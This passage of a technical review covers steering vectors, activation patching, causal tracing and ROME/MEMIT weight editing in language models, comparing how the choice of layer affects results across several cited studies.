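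The comparison between Qwen and Llama on refusal is fairer, since the candidates in both models were layers 10, 16 and 20. Steering worked best at layer 20 in Qwen and at layer 10 in Llama. But even at layer 20, steering had the wrong effect on 71 per cent of inputs in Qwen. Layer 10 did worse than layer 20 in this test of Qwen, yet the trimmed vector raised refusals to 98 per cent in full answers when applied at layer 10. The best layer can thus depend on the vector and the measurement as much as on the behaviour.

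In *Steering off Course* (2025), Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 11 simple tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, naming a country's capital or translating a word. A model can normally learn such a task from a few examples in the prompt. The researchers tried to replace those examples with a vector at a single layer, and tested every layer.

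They used two kinds of vector, function vectors and task vectors. To make a function vector, they chose the attention heads that seemed most important for learning from examples, averaged each head's output over prompts with ten examples, and summed the averages. They then added this vector to the residual stream of a prompt without examples. A task vector is the residual stream at one layer of a prompt with five examples, and it replaces the stream at the same layer of a prompt without examples.

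The next table shows the share of model-task pairs in which the vector achieved at least half, or at least 90 per cent, of the model's accuracy with five examples in its prompt.

| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, standard settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. Task vectors often worked well at their best layer but poorly on average across layers, so a small error in choosing the layer could make them less effective. All seven models with at least 13 billion parameters responded reasonably well to task vectors, but the researchers found no general link between success and the number of layers, the number of heads or other design features.

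These failures are convincing because the researchers searched a wide range of settings. For function vectors, they tried strengths from 0.5 to 64 and between 2 and 1,024 heads, and reported the best combination for each model and task. Picking the best of so many settings with only 50 test words per task should overstate how well function vectors work. Even so, in about a quarter of cases, a function vector didn't reach half of the normal accuracy.

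An intervention's other settings also affect which layers seem to work. On a task of naming capitals, function vectors had little effect on Mistral 7B until they included 128 attention heads, and they kept improving up to 512. A layer sweep with ten heads, which is enough for GPT-J, would have made it seem that no layer of Mistral could be steered.

Vectors transfer more reliably between versions of the same model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained vectors for all layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and moved each one to the same layer of the model's instruction-tuned version. The transferred vectors produced 94 per cent of the gain from vectors trained for that version. In the opposite direction, the figure was only 38 per cent.

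### Best layers for different inputs

Even for one behaviour in one model, the best layer may depend on the prompt. Gadgil and colleagues studied this with 13 sets of 1,000 two-choice questions, each set about a trait such as narcissism or openness. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at every layer with seven strengths α from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question and strength, they calculated

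m(α) = log p(wanted answer) − log p(unwanted answer)

and fitted a straight line to the seven values. They call its slope the steerability. With a slope of 1, raising α by 1 multiplies the odds of the wanted answer by e, or about 2.7. A negative slope means that steering backfires. An advantage of this measure is that it uses the whole range of doses, so the result doesn't depend on a single one.

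The best layer for a question differed from the best overall layer by an average of 3.8 layers in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. Choosing the best layer for each question in hindsight increased steerability by 55 per cent in Llama and 86 per cent in Qwen. These increases are upper limits, because the highest of more than 30 slopes can't be lower than the slope at one fixed layer. Some of the variation may come from trivial features of a question, such as its exact wording.

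To find out how much of this is predictable, the researchers trained a small neural network to choose the layer from a numerical summary of the prompt, and tested it on new questions. They compared it with always using the layer that had the highest average steerability for the behaviour being steered.

| Model and type of vector | Fixed layer | Predicted layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, same vector for all inputs | 1.26 | 1.50 |
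| Llama-2-7B-Chat, vector adapted to the input | 2.10 | 2.36 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, same vector for all inputs | 1.49 | 1.68 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, vector adapted to the input | 1.89 | 2.07 |

With the same vector for all inputs, choosing the layer increased steerability by 19 per cent in Llama and 12 per cent in Qwen. The share of questions on which steering moved the model in the right direction rose from 75 to 85 per cent in Llama, but only from 83 to 85 per cent in Qwen. These gains were well below what was possible in hindsight. Adapting the vector to the input while keeping the layer fixed had a larger effect, increasing steerability by 67 per cent in Llama and 26 per cent in Qwen.

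The predictor also helped when the researchers added text encouraging or discouraging the behaviour to the prompt, and when they tested Qwen3-32B, a newer model with 64 layers. On longer answers about safety, Llama's steerability at the fixed layer was −0.05, so steering had almost no average effect. At the predicted layers it was 0.86, though steering worked in the right direction on only 56 per cent of prompts. With adapted vectors for truthfulness in Qwen, the predicted layers did slightly worse than the fixed layer, but the difference was within the margin of error.

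Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the best layer depends on the input because one behaviour can involve different concepts, which a model represents at different layers. For example, positive sentiment may be about the acting in a film review and about the food in a restaurant review. They also constructed a tiny model with four possible inputs, two of which are best steered at its first layer and two at its second. This proves that the best layer can depend on the input, but not that their explanation holds in real models. Differences in how later layers respond to steering could also contribute, since Skifstad and colleagues found that the Jacobians of Gemma-2-2B's middle layers vary considerably between prompts.

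### One layer or several

If no single layer is best for every input, steering at several layers might seem a safer choice. But older steering methods produce worse text when applied at too many layers, as Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) note in *First-Order Steering*. They therefore compared their own method with older ones at a single layer. The aim was to make models use elaborate analogies, bullet points or archaic language, alone or in combination. For their own method, they first trained a small set of weight changes for each style, and then converted these into steering vectors. If s is the strength of the weight changes, a layer's output for an input x is approximately

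h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s · ∂h/∂s

where the derivative is taken at s = 0. The steering vector is the average of this derivative over many prompts.

They chose the layer by how clearly its activations separated texts with and without the style. With the best version of the new vectors, a classifier found the requested styles in the answers on average 64.7 per cent of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, compared with 25.4 per cent for the best older method. In Mistral 7B, the figures were 42.5 and 39.2 per cent. In Qwen, how the vector was made therefore mattered a great deal even with the layer held fixed.

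Kunda and colleagues point out that their vectors can also be added at every layer whose weights were changed, which could strengthen the effect. But this usually increases the total dose as well. It could also cause errors to build up from layer to layer, because each vector is accurate only for small changes around the model's normal activations, and the vectors added at earlier layers move the residual stream away from those activations.

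Training the vectors together should reduce this problem, because each can adjust to the others. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, vectors at all layers beat the best single-layer vector by only 2.8 points in Qwen and 1.1 in Llama. Under greedy decoding, several single-layer vectors in Qwen did at least as well as the full set.

Gadgil and colleagues steered at the two or three layers that their predictor ranked highest for each input. On two-choice questions, two layers worked best when all inputs shared a vector, but one layer worked better when the vector was adapted to the input. For longer answers, two or three layers generally worked better than one.

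## Patching activations between two runs

Activation patching avoids the problem of poorly built steering vectors because it uses activations that the model itself produced. But a patched activation contains everything that earlier layers have computed at that position, so when patching at a layer changes the output, the relevant computation may have happened in an earlier layer.

### Causal tracing on one fact

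Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find out where a model recalls facts. They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should continue with "Seattle". The method needs three runs:

- In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers store the residual stream at every token and layer.
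- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), which makes "Seattle" less likely.
- In the restored run, they corrupt the subject again, but at one token and one layer they put back the stored clean vector. The later layers then run normally on this mixture.

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.35 in the restored run. The noise has a total effect of 0.50, and restoring the single vector recovers 0.25, half of that.

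Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 of those points. The vectors with large effects were concentrated in two places, the last subject token in the middle layers (the early site) and the last token of the prompt in the final layers (the late site).

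At the early site, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. At the late site, attention mattered more. Meng and colleagues also restored the clean vector at the last subject token while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the vector at the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring it at higher layers worked almost as well as before. A clean vector from a low layer is therefore useful only because later MLPs process it. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies them to the last token. These results do not settle whether tracing also finds the best layer to edit.

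Researchers now rarely use noise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that with slightly less noise, the model can recover the right answer despite the corruption. They recommend using a second prompt instead, which also lets researchers control what differs between the runs. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark. Patching between a prompt for the Colosseum's city and one for its country traces which property the model looks up. The two pairs of prompts may give different layer curves for the same fact.

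More recent models may finish processing the subject earlier. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) froze the residual stream at the subject's tokens after a chosen layer, so that every later layer received the same vector there. On average, the model still gave the right answer if they froze the stream after layer 4.6 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 in Qwen3 8B, although some facts needed 15 or 20 layers. These figures are not directly comparable with the peak at layer 15 of GPT-2 XL, because causal tracing restores a vector only once and leaves the rest of the subject noisy.

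They then looked for the smallest set of layers that could process the subject. In a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, for example, they passed her vector directly from one chosen layer to the next and gave the skipped layers activations for Bill Gates. Most facts needed several layers, but 33 per cent of the sets in Llama and 79 per cent in Qwen skipped at least one layer along the way. For about four facts in five, they also found a second set of layers that produced the right answer, which usually extended deeper into the model. It isn't clear whether the models use these deeper sets without intervention. Still, a peak in a tracing curve does not show that the model can compute the fact only there.

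### Why a patch has to be partial

Suppose that a researcher replaces the residual stream at layer l with the stream from another run, at every token. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens, so that every vector keeps its position. The later layers' computations depend only on their weights and the stream they receive, and both are now the same as in the other run. Every later activation and the next-token prediction must therefore match that run exactly. The recovery score is 1 at every layer, so the researcher learns nothing about the model from the curve. For this reason, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches the stream only at the last token before the model's choice.

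Patching a single token can be informative, but the architecture still fixes both ends of the curve. Take two prompts that differ in one word, "so" or "yet", and end with the same token. Before the first layer, patching the differing word amounts to changing the prompt, so recovery is complete. After the last layer, patching it does nothing, because no attention remains to carry the change to the final token. At the final token, the two values are reversed:

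| Point of the patch | Recovery at the word that differs | Recovery at the final token |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 1 | 0 |
| After the last layer | 0 | 1 |

These four values hold in every standard transformer, so we know before the experiment that patching has an effect at the word in early layers and at the end of the prompt in late layers. The experiment shows at which layers one curve falls and the other rises, and therefore at which layers the information moves.

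The two curves need not cross at a single layer. For several layers, the model may hold the same information at both tokens and need only one copy. Restoring the clean vector at either token is then enough to recover the answer, and corrupting only one of them does no damage. If the model needs both tokens, restoring only one is not enough, and corrupting either one damages the answer. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, restoring tests whether an activation is sufficient, and corrupting tests whether it is necessary. The two procedures can therefore give different layer curves for the same pair of prompts.

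When patching has a similar effect at every layer, the results are weak evidence about which layers matter most. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, compared requests in a style that linguists associate with women, including words like "maybe", with the same requests in a style associated with men. They replaced one layer's activations at a time in Llama 3.2 3B and measured the KL divergence from the original prediction. It was between 6.4 and 6.6 in layers 0 to 7, 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22. They conclude that the strongest causal contributions lie in layers 0 to 7, but patching layer 22 has almost as large an effect, only 17 per cent below the peak. Some of the divergence may also come from general damage to the text, which one could measure by patching between two requests in the same style.

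The layer at which the curve jumps can also depend on the measure. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, which uses GPT-2 Medium and a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15. Its probability jumped around layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly. If the other logits stay the same, raising a token's logit by 2 takes its probability from 1 to 7 per cent, or from 30 to 76 per cent, so probability makes gradual changes look sudden. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, although it can also rise when a patch only lowers the wrong answer's logit. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* also reports that different measures and corruption methods can lead to different conclusions about which parts of a model matter.

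Some researchers reduce the curve to a single layer. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) patches the tokens of an instruction, fits a step function to the share of answers that flip, and calls the layer before the step the "instruction-onset layer". Having a single layer makes models easier to compare, but the fit returns a step even if the curve changes gradually.

### How information moves to the end of the prompt

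The simplest cases involve two neighbouring tokens. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies how a model combines the two tokens of a split word. Patching the second token's activation before layer 1 had no effect, because it did not contain any information about the first token. Patching the attention output of layer 1 closed 53 per cent of the gap between the two runs, more than patching any other single component did. In ordinary two-word phrases, the same layer contributed about an eighth as much.

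In longer prompts, different pieces of information can move at different layers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how a Llama model adds a number of days to a day of the week. The number reaches the last token at layer 15. Patching the starting day at its own token stops working after about layer 17, and the answer appears at the last token around layer 18. The patch stops working because the model has moved the day elsewhere, but someone who patched only the starting day might conclude that the model had finished the addition by layer 17.

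In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) asked models to complete sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam" with "able" or "unable". Replacing "so" with "yet" reverses the answer. In Llama 3 8B, patching activations at the relation word changed the answer in early to middle layers. At the last token of the prompt, patching had little effect in early layers but flipped the answer from about layer 15. Mistral 7B gave similar results. The test set contains only 30 examples, so the exact layer is uncertain.

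They also suggest that higher layers are passive and that swapping their activations cannot reverse the answer. This may be true of a single attention output, but not of the whole residual stream at the last token. After the last layer, that vector alone determines the prediction, so patching it there must transfer the other run's answer.

Patching the same token can also transfer different content at different layers. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies a model that answers questions about images, using pairs of runs in which each kind of content would lead to a different answer letter. Only two text tokens mattered, one that names a shape and a later colon. Up to layer 15, patching the shape token transferred the request, so the model answered the other run's question about its own image. Around layer 20, it transferred an intermediate result, which the paper calls a pointer, in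 36 per cent of cases. Patching the colon transferred the pointer from layers 23 to 29, peaking at 79 per cent at layer 24, and transferred the other run's letter from layer 30 on. Measuring only whether the answer changed would not have revealed these differences.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) uses patching to study why models break instructions like "do not use the word Paris". Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with one-word answers, with and without a ban on the natural answer. Rana then reran the prompt with the ban, replacing the residual stream at the position where the answer begins with the one from the prompt without the ban. The table shows the resulting change in the probability of the forbidden word, in percentage points, for 125 prompts where the model obeyed the ban and 125 where it didn't.

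| Layers | Model obeyed the ban | Model broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | less than 1 either way | less than 1 either way |
| 18–19 | +1 to +3 | −1 to 0 |
| 20–23 | +1 to +6 | −5 to −14 |
| 24–25 | +2 to +7 | −14 to −15 |
| 26–27 | +24 to +38 | −11 to −14 |

Because layer 27 is the last layer, a patch there reproduces the prediction the model makes without the ban. The 38 points are therefore the amount by which the ban had lowered the word's probability. The values are negative where the model disobeyed because, in those cases, the ban had on average made the forbidden word more likely.

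Through layer 17, the position where the answer begins holds little that depends on the ban. Early layers may still process the ban at its own tokens, where, as Rana points out, later layers can read it. This could also explain why the patch had little effect before layer 26 on prompts where the model obeyed, since the remaining layers could suppress the word again after an earlier patch.

Code for patching activations is easy to get wrong. In the first version of the paper, each patch reused a stored state that earlier patches had altered. The corrected version checks that a run with no patches gives the original result. An equally simple test would be to replace everything and check that the model makes the other run's prediction.

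### When later layers no longer need the image

If information has left a token, steering that token should stop working too. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) tested both removal and steering in LLaVA-Next 7B, a model that describes images. It converts an image into a series of tokens and processes them together with the text. The researchers set the residual stream at all image tokens to zero, one layer at a time, and had another model rate the coherence of the description. In early layers, this made the description incoherent. After layer 12 of 32, it had almost no effect.

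They also built steering vectors for 50 pairs of image categories and added them to the image tokens. When they steered a picture of hay bales towards "pizza", for example, the model described an outdoor picnic. Steering worked best at earlier layers, and vectors of the same size had less effect at later ones. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that the model moves the relevant information from the image tokens to the text tokens in the early to middle layers and makes little use of the image tokens after that.

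The steering results support this better than the removal experiment does. The removal experiment's coherence score mostly measures whether the text is well formed, and a fluent description can still be wrong about the image. Setting activations to zero is also such an unusual change that it may disrupt early layers for other reasons. The steering experiment measures whether the description's content changes, although growth of the residual stream could explain part of the decline at later layers.

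Linear probes could still identify the image's category from the image tokens throughout the model. The image tokens therefore keep this information after the later layers have largely stopped using it, so a vector added to these tokens in a late layer is likely to fail even if it represents the right concept.

### Editing a state that the model goes on using

A patch or a steering vector can change a model's answer without changing what the model computes from. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve tested this on a task where every intermediate step has one correct result. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write the state after each one. A state has a visible part, which doesn't depend on the order of the moves, and a hidden bit, which does. The task has two versions, Q8 and D8, with different rules for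 updating the hidden bit.

The researchers edited the residual stream at layer 12, at the token where the model had written the current hidden bit. They first calculated the average stream μ for each state. If s is the current state and s′ is the same state with the opposite hidden bit, the edited vector is

h′ = h + Π(μ(s′) − μ(s))

where Π keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a chosen set of 16 dimensions, out of 3,584. The written token stays the same. If the model uses the edited value, it should apply the next move to s′ instead of s.

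The edit succeeded in 80 per cent of cases in Q8 and 91 per cent in D8, compared with about 2 per cent for edits in 16 random dimensions. In a model trained to write only the final state, the edit did no better than chance. Mistral 7B, trained in the same way as the main model, reached 93 and 94 per cent.

Two further tests suggest that the edit gave the model a state rather than an answer. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the model's next state changed accordingly. They also inserted an activation from another prompt, where the same state had led to a different next bit. The model followed the move in its own prompt in 80 per cent of cases in Q8 and 90 per cent in D8, instead of continuing as the other prompt had.

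The edit was less reliable in Q8 when the model wrote the earlier states itself. It then succeeded in 66 per cent of cases, compared with 90 per cent in D8. The Q8 result was below the 70 per cent threshold that the researchers had set in advance.

They also traced which layers use the edited value. In Q8, blocking one attention connection at layer 22, from the edited token to the position that predicts the next bit, removed 94 per cent of the effect. In D8, blocking four connections between layers 19 and 25 removed 69 per cent. The edited value can therefore stay in the residual stream for about ten layers before the model uses it. Editing the same token after layer 22 would probably be too late in Q8, but the researchers report results only for layer 12 and a neighbouring layer.

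### Function vectors and natural activations

Adding a function vector, the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, also changed the next state in Q8, in 64 per cent of cases. But the vector was 2.2 times as long as the register edit and had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with it. So two interventions at the same layer can have similar success rates while changing the stream in very different ways.

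Shih and colleagues then asked whether function vectors recreate the activations a model produces when it performs a task normally. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on turning verbs into the past tense and Llama 3.1 8B on translating English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten examples. The correct prompt paired every word with the right answer, while the shuffled prompt paired the same answers with the wrong words.

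All interventions took place in the run on the shuffled prompt, at the final token. In the reference condition, the researchers replaced that token's stream with the one from the correct prompt at layer 7 in Qwen or layer 8 in Llama, and at every later layer. This made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts. They compared the other interventions, each at layer 7 or 8 only, by the share of this gain that they achieved:

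| Intervention | Qwen2.5-7B, layer 7 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Another task's function vector, same length as the first | 67% | −3% |
| Random vector of the same length | 18% | −32% |

The natural change is the difference between the final token's activations in the correct and shuffled prompts at that layer. The effective function vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so they clearly did not recreate the model's normal activation at that layer. In Qwen, another task's vector worked at least as well, so even the direction was not very specific to the task.

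The comparison with the reference condition needs some care because that condition also replaces the stream after the last layer, which by itself determines the first token of the answer. Patching the last layer alone would therefore give nearly the same gain. The low scores for a single patch mainly show that the final token doesn't yet hold the decisive information at layer 7 or 8. The heads whose outputs form the function vectors are in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama. The steering vector adds a strongly amplified form of something the model would otherwise compute only several layers later. Patching the natural activation at layer 20 might have worked well, but the study doesn't include a sweep across layers.

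Steering can succeed at a layer where patching fails because a patch can transfer only information already present at that token, while a steering vector can contain information taken from anywhere in the model.

### Adding a vector and subtracting it later

A large, unnatural vector might still lead the model to form a normal representation of the task a few layers later. To test this, the researchers added a function vector v at its usual layer and subtracted the same vector at a later one. Just before the subtraction, the stream has changed by

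v + r

where r is the combined response of the layers in between. Subtracting v leaves only r. If those layers have already converted the vector into a representation that the model can use on its own, the right answer should remain likely.

They tried seven vectors in each model, covering four tasks. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector removed the task-specific effect unless they subtracted it at a late layer. The earliest layer at which much of the effect survived ranged from 22 to 24 in Qwen and from 18 to 25 in Llama. Comparison vectors began to affect the answer from even earlier layers, so an effect that survives a late subtraction is not clear evidence of a task representation either.

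The test shows that the effect still depends on the added vector, but not how later layers use it. It also assumes that the vector is still fully present. If later layers have already removed 30 per cent of v, subtracting all of it leaves −0.3v. For Qwen's vector, this is still about 23 times the natural change and could push the model away from the right answer. The effect could therefore disappear even if r contained something useful.

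The vector does not seem to act directly on the output. In a supplementary comparison, adding it only after the last layer achieved −3 per cent of the reference gain in Qwen and 6 per cent in Llama, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers do not rely on this comparison, because a numerical check on another of its conditions narrowly failed. Together with the subtraction test, the result suggests that the vector has to remain in the stream until fairly late layers respond to it.

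The vector doesn't simply mean "give the correct answer" either. The researchers wrote prompts that stated which of two arbitrary labels stood for the correct answer, and they varied the assignment. The unsteered models usually followed it, but the effect of steering did not switch when the labels were swapped.

The main comparison covers one task, one layer and one strength for each model, all selected because steering worked well there. The contrast between Qwen and Llama could come from any of these choices. The single-layer patch changed the activation only at the final token. The activations at the tokens of the ten examples still came from the shuffled prompt, and the information about the task may still have been at those tokens at layers 7 and 8.

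## Editing weights at different layers

A weight edit is permanent, unlike a patch, which lasts for one run. Meng and colleagues developed ROME partly to test their interpretation of causal tracing, which is that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject. If that is right, editing the weights of one of those MLPs should change the fact that the model recalls.

### How ROME writes a fact

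ROME treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the MLP's hidden activation vector, and the value Wk is what the MLP adds to the residual stream. To edit a model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key that represents the Space Needle and a value that leads the model to output "Paris".

To get the key, the researchers run the model on short random texts that end with "Space Needle". They record the inner vector at the last token of the name, at the layer they want to edit, and average it over the texts so that the key depends less on what comes before the name.

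They find the value by gradient descent. They replace the MLP's output at the last token of the name with a trial vector, let the remaining layers run, and adjust the vector until "Paris" becomes likely after a prompt about the Space Needle's location. They also penalize changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", which helps preserve the model's other information about the Space Needle. The weights stay fixed during this step.

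Finally, ROME changes W so that the key k\* produces exactly the new value v\*, while the outputs for other keys change as little as possible. The solution is

W(new) = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)′ / (k\*′C⁻¹k\*)

where C measures how keys are distributed in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. For any other key k, the MLP's output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) · (k\*′C⁻¹k) / (k\*′C⁻¹k\*)

The fraction equals 1 for the Space Needle's own key. If it were 0.05 for the Eiffel Tower's key, the Eiffel Tower would receive 5 per cent of the change.

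The key, the matrix C and the value are all specific to one layer, and the value is fitted to the layers after that one. Researchers therefore have to choose the layer before they start, or repeat the procedure at every layer. Meng and colleagues chose the layer using tracing results averaged over many facts.

### Spreading edits over several layers

Repeated edits to one layer interfere with each other. In GPT-J, ROME worked well for up to 10 facts but had begun to degrade at 32. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced MEMIT, which divides each edit among several layers. In GPT-J, MEMIT edited layers 3 to 8, because tracing suggested that the MLPs up to layer 8 were important for recalling facts.

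MEMIT first finds the change to the residual stream at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then edits layers 3 to 8 in order, starting with an edit to layer 3 that should produce a sixth of this change. It reruns the model to measure how much of the change is still missing, edits layer 4 to produce a fifth of that, and continues until layer 8 supplies the rest. It has to rerun the model because editing layer 3 also changes the inputs to layers 4 to 8, which may then add to the change or cancel part of it.

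MEMIT also minimizes the total squared error over old and new associations, rather than requiring every new key to produce exactly its new value. This change lets it insert thousands of facts at once.

### How researchers score an edit

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records with false statements to insert, for evaluating such edits. Its main scores are:

- Efficacy: how often the new answer is more probable than the true one after the edit.
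- Paraphrase: the same measure for reworded prompts.
- Neighbourhood: how often the true answer remains more probable for similar subjects that share it. After the Space Needle edit, for example, other Seattle landmarks should still be in Seattle.

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one very low score pulls it down sharply. These are results for GPT-J, in per cent:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Combined |
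|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, single edits | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| ROME, single edits | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |
| ROME, 10,000 edits | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT, 10,000 edits | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

Fine-tuning inserts the fact but also gives the new answer for most similar subjects, which efficacy alone would not reveal.

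Meng and colleagues also made ROME edits at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, and generalization peaked at the 18th layer, close to layer 15, where the tracing effect peaked. They took this as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts. But both results are averages over many facts, so they can peak in the same region even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help predict where to edit it. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any middle-layer MLP could store any fact. If so, a successful edit at one layer doesn't show that the original fact was stored there.

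### Tracing effects and edit success

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs in a window of five layers. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, from the first to the last, and calculated a rewrite score:

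(p(after) − p(before)) / (1 − p(before))

Here p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5.

For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for instance at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Edits at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, still worked. Across facts, the tracing effect at layer 6 had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) with the success of an edit there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

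The researchers then used regression to predict the rewrite score. The edit layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent. Together they explained 94.8 per cent, so the tracing effect added almost nothing to a prediction that already included the layer.

The choice of layer explains 94.7 per cent of the variance in ROME's rewrite score, but it matters less than this figure suggests. The average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, where an edit at the subject's token comes too late for attention to carry the change to the answer. If eight layers scored 97 per cent and the ninth scored zero, the layer would explain all of the variance, even though the other eight were equally good. Most of the 94.7 per cent probably reflects the failure at the last layer.

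Scores this close to the maximum also leave little variation for tracing to explain. Paraphrase scores are a better test because they vary more among facts edited at the same layer. The edit layer explained 27.9 per cent of the variance in paraphrase scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3 per cent. Tracing therefore explains slightly more than the main result suggests, but still little.

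Hase and colleagues found that adding tracing to the regression raised the explained variance only from 92.7 to 92.9 per cent, even for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. They tested these facts separately because most facts might be spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of the fact. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero.

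### Making the edit more like the trace

Tracing restores a true answer after noise has damaged the input, whereas ROME inserts a false answer for an undamaged input. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four editing problems that resemble tracing more closely:

- Tracing reversal makes the model give the answer it would give if the subject were noisy.
- Fact erasure lowers the probability of the true answer.
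- Fact amplification raises that probability.
- Fact forcing makes the model give the true answer even though the subject is noisy.

They also tested MEMIT and fine-tuning with a limit on the weight changes. For two of the methods, the table shows the share of variance in the rewrite score that the edit layer explains alone and together with the tracing effect.

| Editing problem | ROME: layer | ROME: both | Fine-tuning five layers: layer | Fine-tuning five layers: both |
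|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a false answer | 94.7% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Tracing reversal | 29.4% | 31.0% | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Fact erasure | 85.7% | 85.8% | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Fact amplification | 88.0% | 88.0% | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Fact forcing | 42.2% | 42.5% | 63.4% | 66.6% |

Tracing helped most in fact forcing with fine-tuning, where it added about three percentage points. Fact forcing uses the same noisy input as tracing but has little practical use. Even for fact forcing, Hase and colleagues found it better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer. Tracing's failure to help with erasure is more surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored should make it easier to remove.

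Their explanation is that an edit at one layer can override what earlier or later layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test this directly, and they found it puzzling because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. Experiments by Sun and colleagues make it less puzzling, because the middle layers appeared to share a format for reading and writing the residual stream.

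An edit can override a fact but also damage other information the model stores about the subject. To measure this damage, Hase and colleagues tested how well the edited model predicted the original model's descriptions of the subject. Edits at later layers generally did less damage, but edits at earlier layers tended to score better on the other measures. The best layer to edit therefore depends partly on how much each kind of error matters to the researcher.

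### Why an edit can succeed at many layers

Steering vectors built from average activations are computed without testing their effect on the downstream layers, which may cancel them or be unaffected by them. ROME and MEMIT search for a new value by running those layers and checking how likely the desired answer becomes. If the layers cancel a direction, moving along it doesn't make the answer more likely, so the search moves in other directions. The search also sets the size of the change, usually up to a limit. Vectors trained separately for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B also worked at most layers, probably for the same reason.

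An edit can still be made too late in the model, as at GPT-J's last layer, or too early. In the first layers, the model may not yet have combined the tokens of the subject's name. The key for "Space Needle" might then resemble the keys for other names that end in the same token, so the edit could affect those names too.

An edit may also fail in situations that the search did not include. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that start with a fully masked answer and fill in its tokens over several steps, in any order. They adapted MEMIT to two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and optimized each edit only for the fully masked answer. With one-token answers, 92 per cent of edits succeeded in LLaDA and 97 per cent in Dream. With four-token answers, success fell to 27 and 34 per cent. In Llama 3 8B, which generates text from left to right,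 success fell only from 98 to 89 per cent.

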